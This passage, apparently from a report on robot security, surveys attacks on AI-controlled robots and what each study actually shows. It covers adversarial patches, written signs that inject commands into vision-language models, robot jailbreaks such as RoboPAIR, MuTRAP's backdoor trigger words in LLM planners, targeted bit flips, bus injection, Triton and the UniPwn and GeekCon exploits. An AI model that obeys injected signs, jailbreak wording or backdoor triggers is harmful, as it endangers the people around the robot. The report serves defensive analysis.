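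In simulation, the patch cut the rate of completed tasks from 98.25% to 5.75%. In what Lu and colleagues call the physical setting, the rate fell to 40.25%. Papers on VLAs do not always use "physical" to mean a test on a real robot. For example, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for patches that were tested in a simulator after being made on a model trained with real-world recordings.

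Han and colleagues designed patches to look like ordinary pictures by altering a normal image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. In the black-box version, the attacker submits images and instructions to the victim model and sees only the movements it predicts. On a benchmark of simulated tasks, the black-box patches succeeded 86.0% of the time when made on a simulation-trained model and 79.3% when made on the model trained with real recordings. An older method adapted for comparison had success rates of 42.3% and 39.3%, respectively.

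Optimizing the patch accounts for only a little over half of the 86% "attack success rate". The rate was already 23.5% with no patch, which suggests that it counts any failed task, and 39.5% with an ordinary, unoptimized picture in view. The 39.5% is arguably more useful to a safety engineer, because it shows that a harmless picture on the table raised the failure rate by two thirds.

They also tested the attack on a real Franka robot arm with one fixed camera. They printed the patch and laid it in the workspace, without changing the instruction or the model, and report that it repeatedly produced the chosen behaviour. Common defences that transform the image before the model processes it did not stop the attack.

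### Signs that a robot obeys

Some newer robots decide what to do next using a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. A written sign can exploit such a model's ability to read, whereas an adversarial patch exploits quirks in a model's features. The operator's instructions and the words in the scene both reach the model as language, and it can't reliably distinguish the operator's words from a stranger's.

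*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studies this attack on drones and vehicles. It assumes that the attacker can put up a sign, knows the general instructions given to the model, and can query the model beforehand but not see inside it. A language model proposes short phrases for the sign and learns from failures. A search program then picks the phrase and colours that work best across a set of images, so the sign works from more than one viewpoint.

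The table gives the share of images for which the model chose the attacker's answer. For the first three rows, the researchers digitally added the signs to images that they had not used in the optimization. For the last two, they printed the signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot vehicle.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
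| Drone picks a roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looks for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car decides how to proceed near pedestrians or traffic | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The last two rows are the main physical evidence, and they are narrower than "physical test" might suggest. They count the model's decisions about photographs, with a second vehicle blocking the way, and not collisions. The whole study used little more than a hundred images. (The paper's introduction also gives a top rate of 95.5% for the police-car task, but the highest figure in its result tables is 92.5%.)

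In a separate experiment, the decisions controlled the flight of a simulated drone. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. When a sign declared the debris-covered roof safe, the drone went there in 92% of runs.

The wording of the sign mattered more than its look. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen colours but poorly chosen words succeeded 6% of the time, signs with well-chosen words in plain black and white 26%, and signs with both well-chosen words and colours 73%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the driving task, so a passer-by might not understand what the sign is for. In one case the model's output included a warning that driving on could cause a collision, but the model still selected that action because the sign suggested it was safe.

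Burbano and colleagues also tested an ordinary adversarial patch on the landing task, using a different model, LLaVA. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded only 40% of the time. They think the model's step-by-step reasoning makes it resistant to patches, although a sign can mislead that same reasoning.

Robot arms have a similar weakness. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026) tests 20 attacks written on signs in a sorting task, across three physical layouts and three phrasings of the user's command. Some of the signs redefine the task, and others are worded as if they came from someone in authority. Telling the model to distrust such text stopped 75–100% of the attacks, depending on the model. A second verification step stopped 85–100%, and masking all the text in the image stopped all of them.

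Masking all text isn't practical for robots that need to read, such as a delivery robot that relies on house numbers and "pavement closed" signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a small robot arm, controlled by GPT-4o, that made two kinds of mistake with written text. When asked to box a toy rabbit, the unprotected system ignored a handwritten note beside the toy warning that the paint was wet. In another trial, it refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". The researchers' own filter handled both scenes correctly, but two scenes are limited evidence.

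The robot could obey only the signs that make it more cautious. That would have dealt with the wet paint, but it would also let anyone stop a robot with a false warning, an attack that *AuthGuard-R* (2026) calls semantic denial of service. This is mainly a nuisance for a delivery robot but would be more serious for an ambulance.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tests notices in the scene by adding their words directly to the robot's list of observations. No camera has to read the notices, so the success rates are upper bounds. Glare, distance and dirt would presumably lower the rates on a street.

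### Talking a robot into it

A jailbreak is a typed or spoken request worded so that a language model does something its training taught it to refuse. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues introduced RoboPAIR, the first well-known automatic method for jailbreaking robots. One language model writes requests, a second scores the replies, and the first tries again. They tested it with white-box access to a self-driving model, grey-box access to a wheeled robot and black-box access to a commercial robot dog, and reported success rates that often reached 100%. Those results are from 2024 models and are weak evidence of how a robot with a current model would respond.

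A robot jailbreak is harder than a chatbot jailbreak in that the reply must be a valid series of commands that the robot can carry out (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026, *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*). Many chatbot jailbreaks fail on robots because the resulting plan contains logical errors or calls functions that do not exist. RoboPAIR therefore checks that the robot could execute the output.

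BadRobot, an early attack, found that a model may refuse a request in words and still produce the commands for it. Presenting harmful requests as scenes from a film also worked. A later attack, Blindfold, uses requests that sound harmless but have dangerous physical effects, so a filter that looks for harmful language has little to detect.

This last problem is hard to fix by examining words alone. Huang and colleagues point out that "move forward" is safe in an open space but catastrophic near a cliff. The natural countermeasure is to check the proposed movement against the robot's surroundings before the motors act. Such a check would also help with innocent mistakes. Huang and colleagues cite research in which two ordinary requests for the same red ball could make a robot behave differently.

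Lack of access limits jailbreaking more than it limits the other attacks. A household robot may listen to anyone in the room, but the delivery robot gets its jobs from the company's cloud service. If it ignores speech from pedestrians, they have no way to jailbreak it.

### The robot that stabbed a toy hand

In October 2026, several news sites reported that a robot had attacked a mock human hand with a knife in a test presented at IROS, a large robotics conference. Koetsier (2026) wrote in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* that the method had a "near-100% success rate across various robot models".

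The story comes from *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Binghamton University in New York. The robot was an arm on a wheeled base, not a humanoid, and the knife and hand were toys. A user asked the robot to serve an apple and added a nonsense word to the request. The language model that plans the robot's tasks then wrote a plan that began normally but ended with cutting the hand.

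The near-100% figure refers to written plans. The researchers tested seven language models with two trigger words each, and between 97.3% and 100% of the triggered requests produced plans with all the harmful steps. They give no success rate for the physical robot. MuTRAP's demonstration page has one video of the robot carrying out a malicious plan and one of it carrying out a harmless plan.

This attack requires more access than one using a paper sign. The nonsense word affects the planner only if the attacker planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger, while someone was adapting the model to the robot's work. To plant it, the attacker must either supply the training examples or control the training. In most of the experiments, a tenth of the examples were poisoned. The attacker does not need access to the robot's hardware or to the large language model on the central server,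 but someone must later get the trigger word into a request.

This attack could plausibly reach a company that buys its models from others. In Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, says that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one trained by a third party.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because even three million ordinary lunch orders might never contain anything like the trigger. When the researchers planted ten trigger words chosen by older methods, other words put in the same place set off the harmful behaviour up to 71.6% of the time, so a tester would almost certainly notice. When they chose the triggers by their own method, the rate was at most 2.5%, and requests with no extra word almost never produced a harmful plan.

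The same group has built a defence, PROTEA, which uses a language model to review each step of a plan in light of the earlier ones. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* gives the example of a robot throwing away a cardboard box, which is harmless unless the robot has just put somebody's medication inside. One of the researchers calls the defence "reasonably accurate", which is encouraging but far from a failure rate of one in a million.

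### Rehearsing the attack

All of these deceptions except the backdoor fit the framework of the safety proof. A misleading poster or a laser aimed at a LiDAR is just another scenario x, which engineers can simulate or stage on a closed street.

An attack adds q × h to the residual risk, where q is the share of missions it affects and h is the share of those that end in harm. Measuring h takes far fewer trials than the 3 million clean missions the company needed to support its claim about ordinary operation. If it stages one kind of attack 299 times, independently, and nobody gets hurt, it can claim with 95% confidence that h is below 1% for that attack.

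But the result depends just as much on q, which the attacker sets by choosing where to plant the input. Suppose the attacker fixes a poster to a lamp post that 200 robots pass every day. Even if h is only 1%, the poster causes two expected harms a day, which is 20 times the threshold of 0.1 for the whole fleet.

The attacker also has some control over h. When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate sign for each landing scene, the success rate rose from 73% to 84%, although those signs did much worse in other scenes. An attacker who knows which crossing the robots use can design a sign for it, and can replace that sign with a better one if it fails. The company's 299 clean runs would then be evidence about the old sign rather than the new one.

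## Attacks on chips, memory, ports and wiring

Unlike a passer-by with a poster, someone who steals a delivery robot has time to open its case and copy its software, disturb its chips while they run, or connect a device to the wires that carry commands to its motors. An attacker who alters parts before delivery can affect many robots at once. Rowhammer, an attack on memory, can be carried out without touching the robot.

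### Debug ports and stored firmware

Engineers fit a robot's circuit board with debug ports so they can inspect its computer during development. Some ports let them halt the processor and read or change its memory. Others are serial connections that print messages while the computer starts and may then offer a login. Manufacturers sometimes leave these ports working for repair staff, and an attacker who opens the case can use them too.

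If the ports are locked, an attacker with suitable equipment can try to read the firmware and the learned model directly from the storage chip, which is often separate from the processor. Unless the manufacturer encrypted the contents, the attacker gets the program, the model's parameters and any keys stored with them.

Copying the firmware changes nothing on the robot. If the thief put the robot back on the street, it would make deliveries with the same failure rate, and no safety test would reveal the theft. But the thief would now be a white-box attacker who could design adversarial patches or choose which bits to flip. Writing to the storage is a more direct attack because it replaces φ, the system that the safety proof describes.

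Manufacturers can permanently disable the ports before sale, or require a different password for each robot. They can also encrypt the storage and keep the key inside the processor. Giving each robot its own keys limits the damage if these protections fail, because the thief can't use one robot's keys to unlock the other 9,999.

### Making a chip skip a check

Locks of this kind depend on a chip checking something, such as whether a password is correct. Glitching, a form of fault injection, disrupts that check. The attacker briefly lowers the chip's supply voltage or adds an extra tick to its clock. Some of the chip's circuits then don't finish their work in time, and the processor may skip an instruction. If the skipped instruction was meant to reject a wrong password, the chip continues as if the password were correct.

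The attacker has to reach the chip's power or clock connections, or hold a small electromagnetic coil close to it. The timing is hard to get right, but the attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in 10,000 works (an invented figure) and each takes a second, the average wait is less than three hours. If the chip checks the password twice and the attacker has to disrupt both checks independently, the odds fall to one in 100 million and the average wait rises to about three years. Designers add random delays between the checks so that one well-timed pair of glitches doesn't defeat both. Some chips also have sensors that reset them when the voltage or clock signal is abnormal.

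In December 2023, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob of the Technical University of Berlin presented a voltage glitch that gave them full access to Tesla's Autopilot computer, including its software and stored user data. They attacked the circuit board and did not make a car drive dangerously. Their attack is good evidence that an owner or thief can bypass the computer's security protections, but little evidence of what an attacker could then do on the road.

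### False messages on the motor bus

The wires to the motors can be an easier target than the chips. On a CAN bus, many small computers share one pair of wires. Each message carries a number that identifies its subject, such as the speed of the left wheel, but nothing that proves who sent it, so any device on the wires can send a speed command that the motor controller cannot distinguish from a real one.

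If the robot's driver program sends 50 commands a second and the attacker's device sends 1,000, about 95% of the commands that reach the controller are false. CAN messages include a checksum that catches nearly all corruption from electrical noise, but the attacker's device can compute a correct checksum for each false message. Some simpler motors take their speed from the length of electrical pulses on a wire, and those pulses carry no proof of origin either.

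Criminals already use bus injection to steal cars. In 2022, thieves in London stole a Toyota RAV4 belonging to Ian Tabor, a car-security researcher. Ken Tindell's *CAN Injection* (2023) explains how thieves reach the bus through the wiring behind a headlight and send a false message that a valid key is present. The attack does not interfere with how the car drives.

The evidence of dangerous movement comes from laboratory attacks on RAVEN II, a surgical robot that a surgeon operates remotely. Ekenna and Acharya (2020), in *Clustering and Analysis of Vulnerabilities Present in Different Robot Types*, report that these earlier attacks could make the robot's arms jump or could halt the system during surgery. The attacks interfered with the robot's control system, so they show what false commands can do, but they don't show that someone could clip a device to the wires of a hospital robot.

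The direct remedy is to add a code to each message that only a holder of a secret key can compute, along with a counter to prevent an attacker from reusing a recorded message. Many older CAN devices have no room for this because a standard message holds only eight bytes of data. A motor controller can also refuse any speed above a fixed limit, which helps against software bugs as well as attackers. The RAVEN II researchers used a model of the robot's physics to predict a command's effect before the motors carried it out.

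### Parts altered before delivery

An attacker in the supply chain could add a component to a circuit board, change the design of a chip or load different firmware into a motor controller before the part reaches the robot company. The altered part might leak data, or work normally until a certain date or signal.

Testing robots is a poor defence against altered parts, because a dormant part doesn't add to the test robots' failure rate, and an attacker may alter only a later batch that those robots never contained. Companies can also inspect samples, compare them with a trusted reference and buy parts with a built-in key for verifying their identity. None of these checks is conclusive, because companies can't take every chip apart, and a chip whose design was altered at the factory can still have a genuine key.

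The pagers that exploded across Lebanon in September 2024 showed that an attacker with enough resources can tamper with thousands of devices before delivery. That operation needed explosives and an elaborate cover, and no equivalent attack on robots is well documented. A company that runs lunch-delivery robots could reasonably worry more about its debug ports than about this kind of tampering.

### Inside commercial robots

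Researchers who take robots apart have mostly found basic mistakes. In *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches argues for attacking robots to protect them, and his case studies include the teardown of an industrial collaborative robot. His earlier manual, *RHM 0.4* (2022), examines the file systems of two commercial robots, the UR3 arm and the MiR-100, a wheeled robot that carries goods around factories and hospitals.

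Public vulnerability records from 2020 list several flaws in the MiR-100 robot. Its computer had no password on its startup settings, so anyone with physical access could boot the computer from their own storage device. Its safety controller still had the manufacturer's default password, so anyone who could connect to it could load a modified program and disable the emergency stop that triggered when obstacles came too close. The robot would otherwise have navigated normally, so its owner might not have noticed the change until it failed to stop.

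More recent machines have some of the same problems. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that a humanoid already on sale had two layers of encryption but used fixed keys, which let the researcher decrypt its configuration files away from the robot.

These findings are more useful than a demonstration on a development board because they concern products that customers could buy, though they are flaws rather than recorded injuries. A robot-security company partly funded Mayoral-Vilches's research, so he has some interest in robots looking insecure, but a default password on a safety controller is a bad flaw whoever reports it. His manual says that manufacturers take several years on average to deal with a known flaw. Physical flaws could take longer, because a company can send out new software overnight but has to recall a robot to replace a chip.

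Published records cover hardware much less than software. Ekenna and Acharya sorted 179 entries in a public database of robot vulnerabilities into a group of 120 about networks and authentication and a group of 59 about software errors in handling memory. Hardware may get less coverage because it costs more to study. Anyone can download a robot's software, but a teardown requires buying the robot.

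### One bit in a learned model

Faults in memory can also damage the learned model itself. A model consists largely of weights, and many models store each weight in 16-bit floating point. One bit gives the sign, five give an exponent and ten give a fraction. For ordinary values, a positive weight is

2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

The weight 0.5 has a fraction of zero and the exponent bits 01110, or 14 in decimal, so its value is 2⁻¹. If the highest exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. If the lowest fraction bit flips instead, the weight becomes about 0.5005, a change nobody would notice. Every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in the highest exponent position, so one flip can do this kind of damage to almost any weight in a typical model.

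Rowhammer uses software to cause such flips. Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a row of cells, and refreshes the charge many times a second because it leaks. Repeatedly opening one row disturbs the charge in the rows next to it. If this happens often enough between two refreshes, a bit flips. A program can use this to change data it has no permission to touch.

The attacker needs to run a program in the same memory as the model. On the delivery robot, the attacker must first install software. But if a company runs its models on rented, shared computers, the attacker could be another customer.

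Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to use Rowhammer against a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models. They attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory, and caused eight bit flips across the four sections of memory they tested. They used four of these flips against five image-recognition models.

Two of those flips landed on the highest exponent bit of a weight. Either one alone cut the accuracy of the ResNet50 model from 80% to less than 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among its 1,000 categories. The other two landed in the fraction bits and had almost no effect. When an attempt did little damage, the researchers moved the model to another place in memory and tried again. Eight attempts were usually enough.

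The same attack caused no bit flips on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080, and the researchers had switched off error correction on the A6000. The models classified photographs and did not control robots. Other types of memory are also vulnerable. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which flipping a bit took 139,000 row openings in DDR3, an older type, but only 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type common in small computers.

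### Bit flips in models that move robots

Many companies store weights as 8-bit integers to save memory, which rules out a jump from 0.5 to 32,768. Gao, Chen and colleagues found in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) that random flips did very little to VLAs stored this way. They then chose the flips that they calculated would push the robot's movements furthest in one direction. The table gives the share of simulated tasks that each model completed.

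| Model and tasks | No flips | Chosen flips | After chosen flips | After 300 random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 88% | 3 | 0% | 80% |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 50% | 1 | 0% | Not reported |
| π₀, spatial tasks | 70% | About 100 | 0% | Little change |
| π₀.₅, spatial tasks | 93% | 300 | 0% | 97% |

Three bit flips shifted each of OpenVLA's movements only moderately, but the errors built up over about 200 steps. The two π models, which produce a movement by gradually refining random noise, needed far more flips. Gao and colleagues say they have not shown that the refining is the reason.

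Another test used a physical robot arm that had to put a block in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with the original model, 16 of 20 with 100 random changes and none of 20 with 100 chosen changes. A collaborator made these changes by editing the model's weights in software to match the values that bit flips would have produced, without flipping any bits in the robot's memory. The test therefore shows that the damage carries over to a real arm, but not whether an attacker could cause it through the hardware.

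A robot that fails every task is easy to notice. Gao and colleagues tried to make a model fail only when a certain pattern was in view, but it stopped working in ordinary scenes too. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 68 bit flips to make a model fail only when a chosen object, such as a red mug, was in view. Sixty of the flips strengthened one channel's response to the mug and suppressed its response to everything else. The other eight amplified the channel's response until it disrupted the robot's movements.

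In one set of trials, the altered model never completed its task with the red mug in view. It succeeded about 96% of the time with a green mug and 83% with an orange one. Across two VLAs and four sets of tasks, success in scenes without added objects fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the change, as with MuTRAP's trigger words. This experiment was also run in simulation with a white-box attacker.

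Causing 68 particular flips in real memory would be difficult. The most vulnerable GPU in published tests yields about 377,000 flips per gigabyte, which is only about one bit in 20,000. The attacker would have to place each chosen weight over a cell that flips in the right direction. Causing one to five flips seems much more achievable, and an attacker who knows which cells are weak could search for harmful flips among those. Restarting the robot would undo a Rowhammer attack, provided it reloads the model from an intact copy in storage.

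### Random errors and chosen ones

Memory also fails by accident, when cosmic rays flip bits or chips wear out. Safety engineers account for this by giving each part a failure rate, usually in failures per billion hours.

Suppose random errors flip 1,000 bits per billion hours in the memory that holds the robot's model (again an invented figure). A robot that works eight hours a day would have one flip in about 340 years, and would take about 100,000 years to reach the 300 random flips that OpenVLA tolerated. The whole fleet would have about 29 flips a year, nearly all of them harmless. An engineer could reasonably conclude that memory errors add almost nothing to the residual risk.

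That calculation does not apply to an attacker, who needs only three flips and chooses where they go. A 7-billion-parameter model stored as 8-bit integers has 56 billion bits. The chance that three random flips would hit the three bits an attacker chose is about 3 in 10³², although many other combinations would presumably do damage too. *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha et al., 2019) found the same contrast in driving software. Its learned search found 561 safety-critical faults in simulation in under four hours, while several weeks of random faults produced none.

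Error correction gives limited protection against both kinds of flip. A common scheme adds 8 check bits to every 128 bits of data. It can repair any single flip in that group and detect any two. If three or more bits flip, the circuit may treat them as a single error, change the wrong bit and pass on corrupted data without a warning.

This protects very well against chance flips, because two independent flips in a gigabyte of memory fall in the same group only about one time in 67 million. It would also have stopped GPUHammer, whose flips were all single. On that GPU, it took up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

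Error correction doesn't stop a stronger attack. Rowhammer attackers have to open decoy rows to distract the memory's built-in protection, and earlier attacks on GPUs put as much effort into the decoys as into the rows that do damage. The attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) opens the damaging rows more often and produces thousands of times as many bit flips as GPUHammer, enough that some fall in the same group. Across four types of GPU, with error correction off, it produced 387 double flips and two triple flips.

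With error correction switched on, the A6000 crashed about once an hour because of double bit flips. An ordinary program could also use bit flips to gain full control of the computer, partly because the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to shut down after detecting an error, and programs could still use the corrupted data in that time. NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the main defence against these attacks.

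Robot companies can protect the weights that matter most. In simulation, Gao and colleagues protected one early layer of OpenVLA, about 3% of its weights, and then let the attacker search again for the best remaining bits. The robot still completed 60% of its tasks after 100 chosen flips. The same approach failed for π₀, even with 14% of the weights protected in the part that generates movements. A company could also regularly check all the weights against a cryptographic fingerprint of the originals. A simple checksum would be weaker, because an attacker might choose flips that leave the checksum unchanged.

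A robot that detects an error must still decide how to respond, and the usual safe response is to stop. Stopping is sensible for a random double flip that might happen once in the life of a fleet. But an attacker who can cause a double flip every hour can make the robot stop repeatedly, perhaps halfway across a road.

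## Malware in robots

Malware lets an attacker control a robot remotely for months at a time. It also changes φ, which represents the tested system in the residual-risk formula.

### From entry to spread

Malicious code goes through much the same stages on a robot as on an office computer. It first has to get in, which on the delivery robot might happen over the Bluetooth link that technicians use for setup, over the internal message network, or through a software update. It often gets in because a program treats outside data as an instruction. For example, a setup program that expects the name of a Wi-Fi network may run a command entered in place of the name.

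The attacker then seeks control of root, the administrator account that can change anything on the computer. On many robots this takes no extra work, because the flawed program already runs as root.

Code that exists only in working memory disappears when the robot restarts. To make the code persist, the attacker adds it to the startup routine or the firmware, and may also block updates that would remove it. The code can then copy camera footage, lock the owner out or change how the robot moves. A worm also searches for other machines and infects them in the same way.

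Malware, like a compromised part from the supply chain, can stay dormant until the safety tests are over. It could also detect when a test is under way, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did to cut pollution only during official emissions tests.

### The computer that drives the motors

Some robots have separate computers for AI and for movement. The AI computer sends a request such as "walk forward at half a metre per second". The movement computer calculates many times a second how much force each joint needs, and may refuse a request or stop the robot when something is in the way.

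An intruder on the AI computer can make only the requests that the motor computer accepts. Those requests can still be dangerous, because a robot can walk into a road at an acceptable speed. But an intruder with root access to the motor computer can remove the checks. On the G1 EDU, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, the motor computer also runs the camera and speakers, so root access to it amounts to control of the whole robot, according to Xakep's Russian-language report *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026).

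The delivery robot has one more device in the chain, a motor controller that runs its own firmware. If that controller enforces a maximum speed and the intruder can't rewrite its firmware, root access to the main computer won't let the intruder drive the robot above that speed. An attacker who wants to hurt people therefore has a reason to target whichever device enforces the last limit.

### Triton

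In 2017, intruders installed malware on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such plants have one control system that runs the process and a second, the safety instrumented system, that shuts the process down if a pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. This plant used Triconex safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. Each has three processors that run the same program and vote on the result, so a random fault in one of them does no harm.

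The security company FireEye described the attack that December in *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON"*. The intruders had gained access to a Windows computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. They used it to run a program disguised as a tool for reading the controllers' logs. The program could send commands in the controllers' unpublished protocol, so someone had worked out how that protocol functioned.

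Each controller has a physical key switch that blocks new programs when set to "run", but staff had left the switches on "program". The malware used a previously unknown flaw in the firmware to add its own code to the controller's memory. This code was meant to let the intruders read and change the memory at will, even after someone turned the key back to "run", while the ordinary safety program carried on as usual.

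A mistake by the intruders exposed them. In June a controller shut down part of the plant, and engineers assumed it was an equipment fault. In August several controllers did the same. FireEye found that the processors had compared their copies of the program, detected a mismatch and stopped the process. Engineers had designed that comparison to catch random faults. Investigators then found the malware, and nobody was hurt.

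Investigators never found the instructions that the intruders meant to run next. FireEye pointed out that the intruders could already have shut down the plant through the ordinary control system, so their work on the safety controllers suggests that they wanted to cause physical damage. In March 2022, US prosecutors unsealed charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian state research institute.

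Triton undermines a standard calculation in safety engineering. Suppose the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once in ten years on average, and the safety controller fails to respond one time in 1,000. If the two events are independent, the tank explodes on average once in 10,000 years. If malware has silently disabled the controller, the tank explodes on average once in ten years, and an intruder who also controls the process can cause an explosion the same day.

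The attackers had to tailor Triton to one model of controller, and attacking another plant would have meant repeating much of the work. The company's 10,000 identical robots would not have this protection.

### A surgical robot and a factory arm

Researchers have also built robot malware as a warning. In *Smart Malware that Uses Leaked Control Data of Robotic Applications* (2019), Chung and colleagues attacked RAVEN II, the surgical robot from the earlier laboratory attacks, with no patient involved. They exploited weaknesses in ROS, the robot's middleware, to follow the movements of its arms. Their program used machine learning to judge when a hypothetical operation had reached a critical stage, and only then interfered.

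Suppose an operation lasts two hours, of which two minutes are critical. A brief random fault has a 1 in 60 chance of falling within those two minutes, while malware can wait for them every time. Chung and colleagues also warn that if the interference resembles an accidental failure, the hospital will probably treat it as one.

Also in 2019, Mayoral-Vilches and others built Akerbeltz, which they called the first known ransomware for industrial robots. They demonstrated it on a robot from Universal Robots, a leading maker of arms that work alongside people. Ordinary ransomware encrypts documents, but a robot arm holds few valuable ones, so the pressure to pay would come from the idle production line. The researchers said they published the work partly because manufacturers ignored reports of flaws.

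Universal Robots' controllers had another serious flaw in 2026. According to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*, anyone who could reach one network service on the controllers could run commands with full privileges and no password. The service had to be switched on for this to work, and company firewalls normally block access to it from the internet. Version 5.25.1 of the software fixes the flaw. The article describes no malware, although its headline says that malware is targeting industrial robots. It says that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had received no reports of attacks using this flaw.

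### UniPwn

Much of the recent public evidence is about Unitree, which sells robot dogs and humanoids. Security researchers study its robots largely because they can afford them, so the number of known flaws is weak evidence that rival robots are safer.

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an exploit that affected Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) described it as the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

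During setup, the robots received the name and password of the owner's Wi-Fi network over Bluetooth. They encrypted this exchange, but every robot used the same keys, which Makris had published in July, and the login check accepted anyone who had those keys. The robot then passed the network name and password to a script that ran as root, without checking them for commands. Anyone within Bluetooth range could therefore take full control of a robot in a single step.

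The published demonstration only restarted the robot. Makris said an attacker could also hide code in the startup routine, copy data out and block new firmware, and that infected robots could easily infect one another. The demonstration didn't test these possibilities.

AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory on one of the flaws, lists the tested firmware as 1.0.19 to 1.1.8 on the Go2 and 1.30 to 1.4.4 on the G1. The researchers first contacted Unitree in May, and in July the company said a fix might take years. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not fixed this flaw.

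The advisory also describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over a robot during a hostage situation and walks it towards other robots to infect them. A worm that spreads between laptops over Bluetooth can't move the laptop it infects, so it depends on somebody carrying one laptop near another.

Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and use an isolated Wi-Fi network. He added that they would need to hack their own robots to secure them properly.

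### The audit of the G1

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) examined Unitree's own software on the G1. The robot connected to two servers within five seconds of starting, and sent a status report every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. The reports covered the battery, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and which services were running. The servers are in China, according to IEEE Spectrum. This is data collection by the manufacturer rather than malware, but the distinction may not matter to an owner who never agreed to it.

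The evidence comes from a ten-minute recording, long enough for two or three reports of about 4.6 kilobytes each, or roughly 120 bits per second. The paper also gives a rate of 1.03 million bits per second for one of the two connections, over 8,000 times as much, without explaining the difference. The higher rate would be more than enough for sound or video. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found programs on the robot that capture both, but say they could not confirm that it sent either to the servers. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), the longer report behind the audit, calls the evidence "unequivocal", but for sound and video it claims only that the robot has the capability.

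In a second experiment, the team installed an AI attack agent on the robot and directed it at Unitree's cloud service. The agent, called CAI, uses language models to look for security flaws. It mapped the robot's connections and tried to log in anonymously, but the server refused. It also prepared logins using certificates, which the team did not try for ethical reasons. The longer report describes the robot as capable of compromising its manufacturer's systems, but the experiment stopped at preparing an attack and doesn't show whether one would have succeeded.

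Alias Robotics, where Mayoral-Vilches works, makes CAI, so it stands to gain from the paper's conclusion that humanoids need AI defences of this kind. The paper rates the G1's security well above the industry average and credits the robot with having no secrets built into its software. The second claim is doubtful, because the paper also describes fixed keys shared across the whole fleet.

### The demonstration at GeekCon

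In 2025, researchers from the Chinese security company Darknavy took over a Unitree humanoid robot by talking to it at GeekCon, a hacking contest. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) reports that the hijacked robot then infected a second one, which had no internet connection, in less than three minutes. It says the infection travelled by NFC, the technology in contactless bank cards, but this may be a mistake because NFC normally works over only a few centimetres. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* mentions only short-range wireless signals.

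GEEKCON (2025), the organizers' more modest account, lists a special award to Shipei Qu and Zikai Xu for remotely hijacking robots through several previously unknown vulnerabilities. It does not name a manufacturer or mention a second robot. Darknavy started the contest and both winners worked there, so the award is not independent confirmation.

The researchers, Qu, Xu and Xiao, gave their own account, *Skynet Starter Kit*, that December at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg. They say that a single spoken or typed sentence jailbroke the humanoid's language model and let them run code as root. Combined with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, this gave them control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet. The summary of the talk lists Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and the LoRa radio standard as ways in for a nearby attacker. It doesn't mention NFC or one robot infecting another, so the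 evidence for that part of the GeekCon demonstration is secondhand.

In most robot jailbreaks, the attacker persuades the model to make the robot move in a harmful way. Here, the attackers used a sentence to get root access to the robot's computer, because the model could run commands on it. An assistant limited to a short list of safe actions would not have given them that access, however they worded the request.

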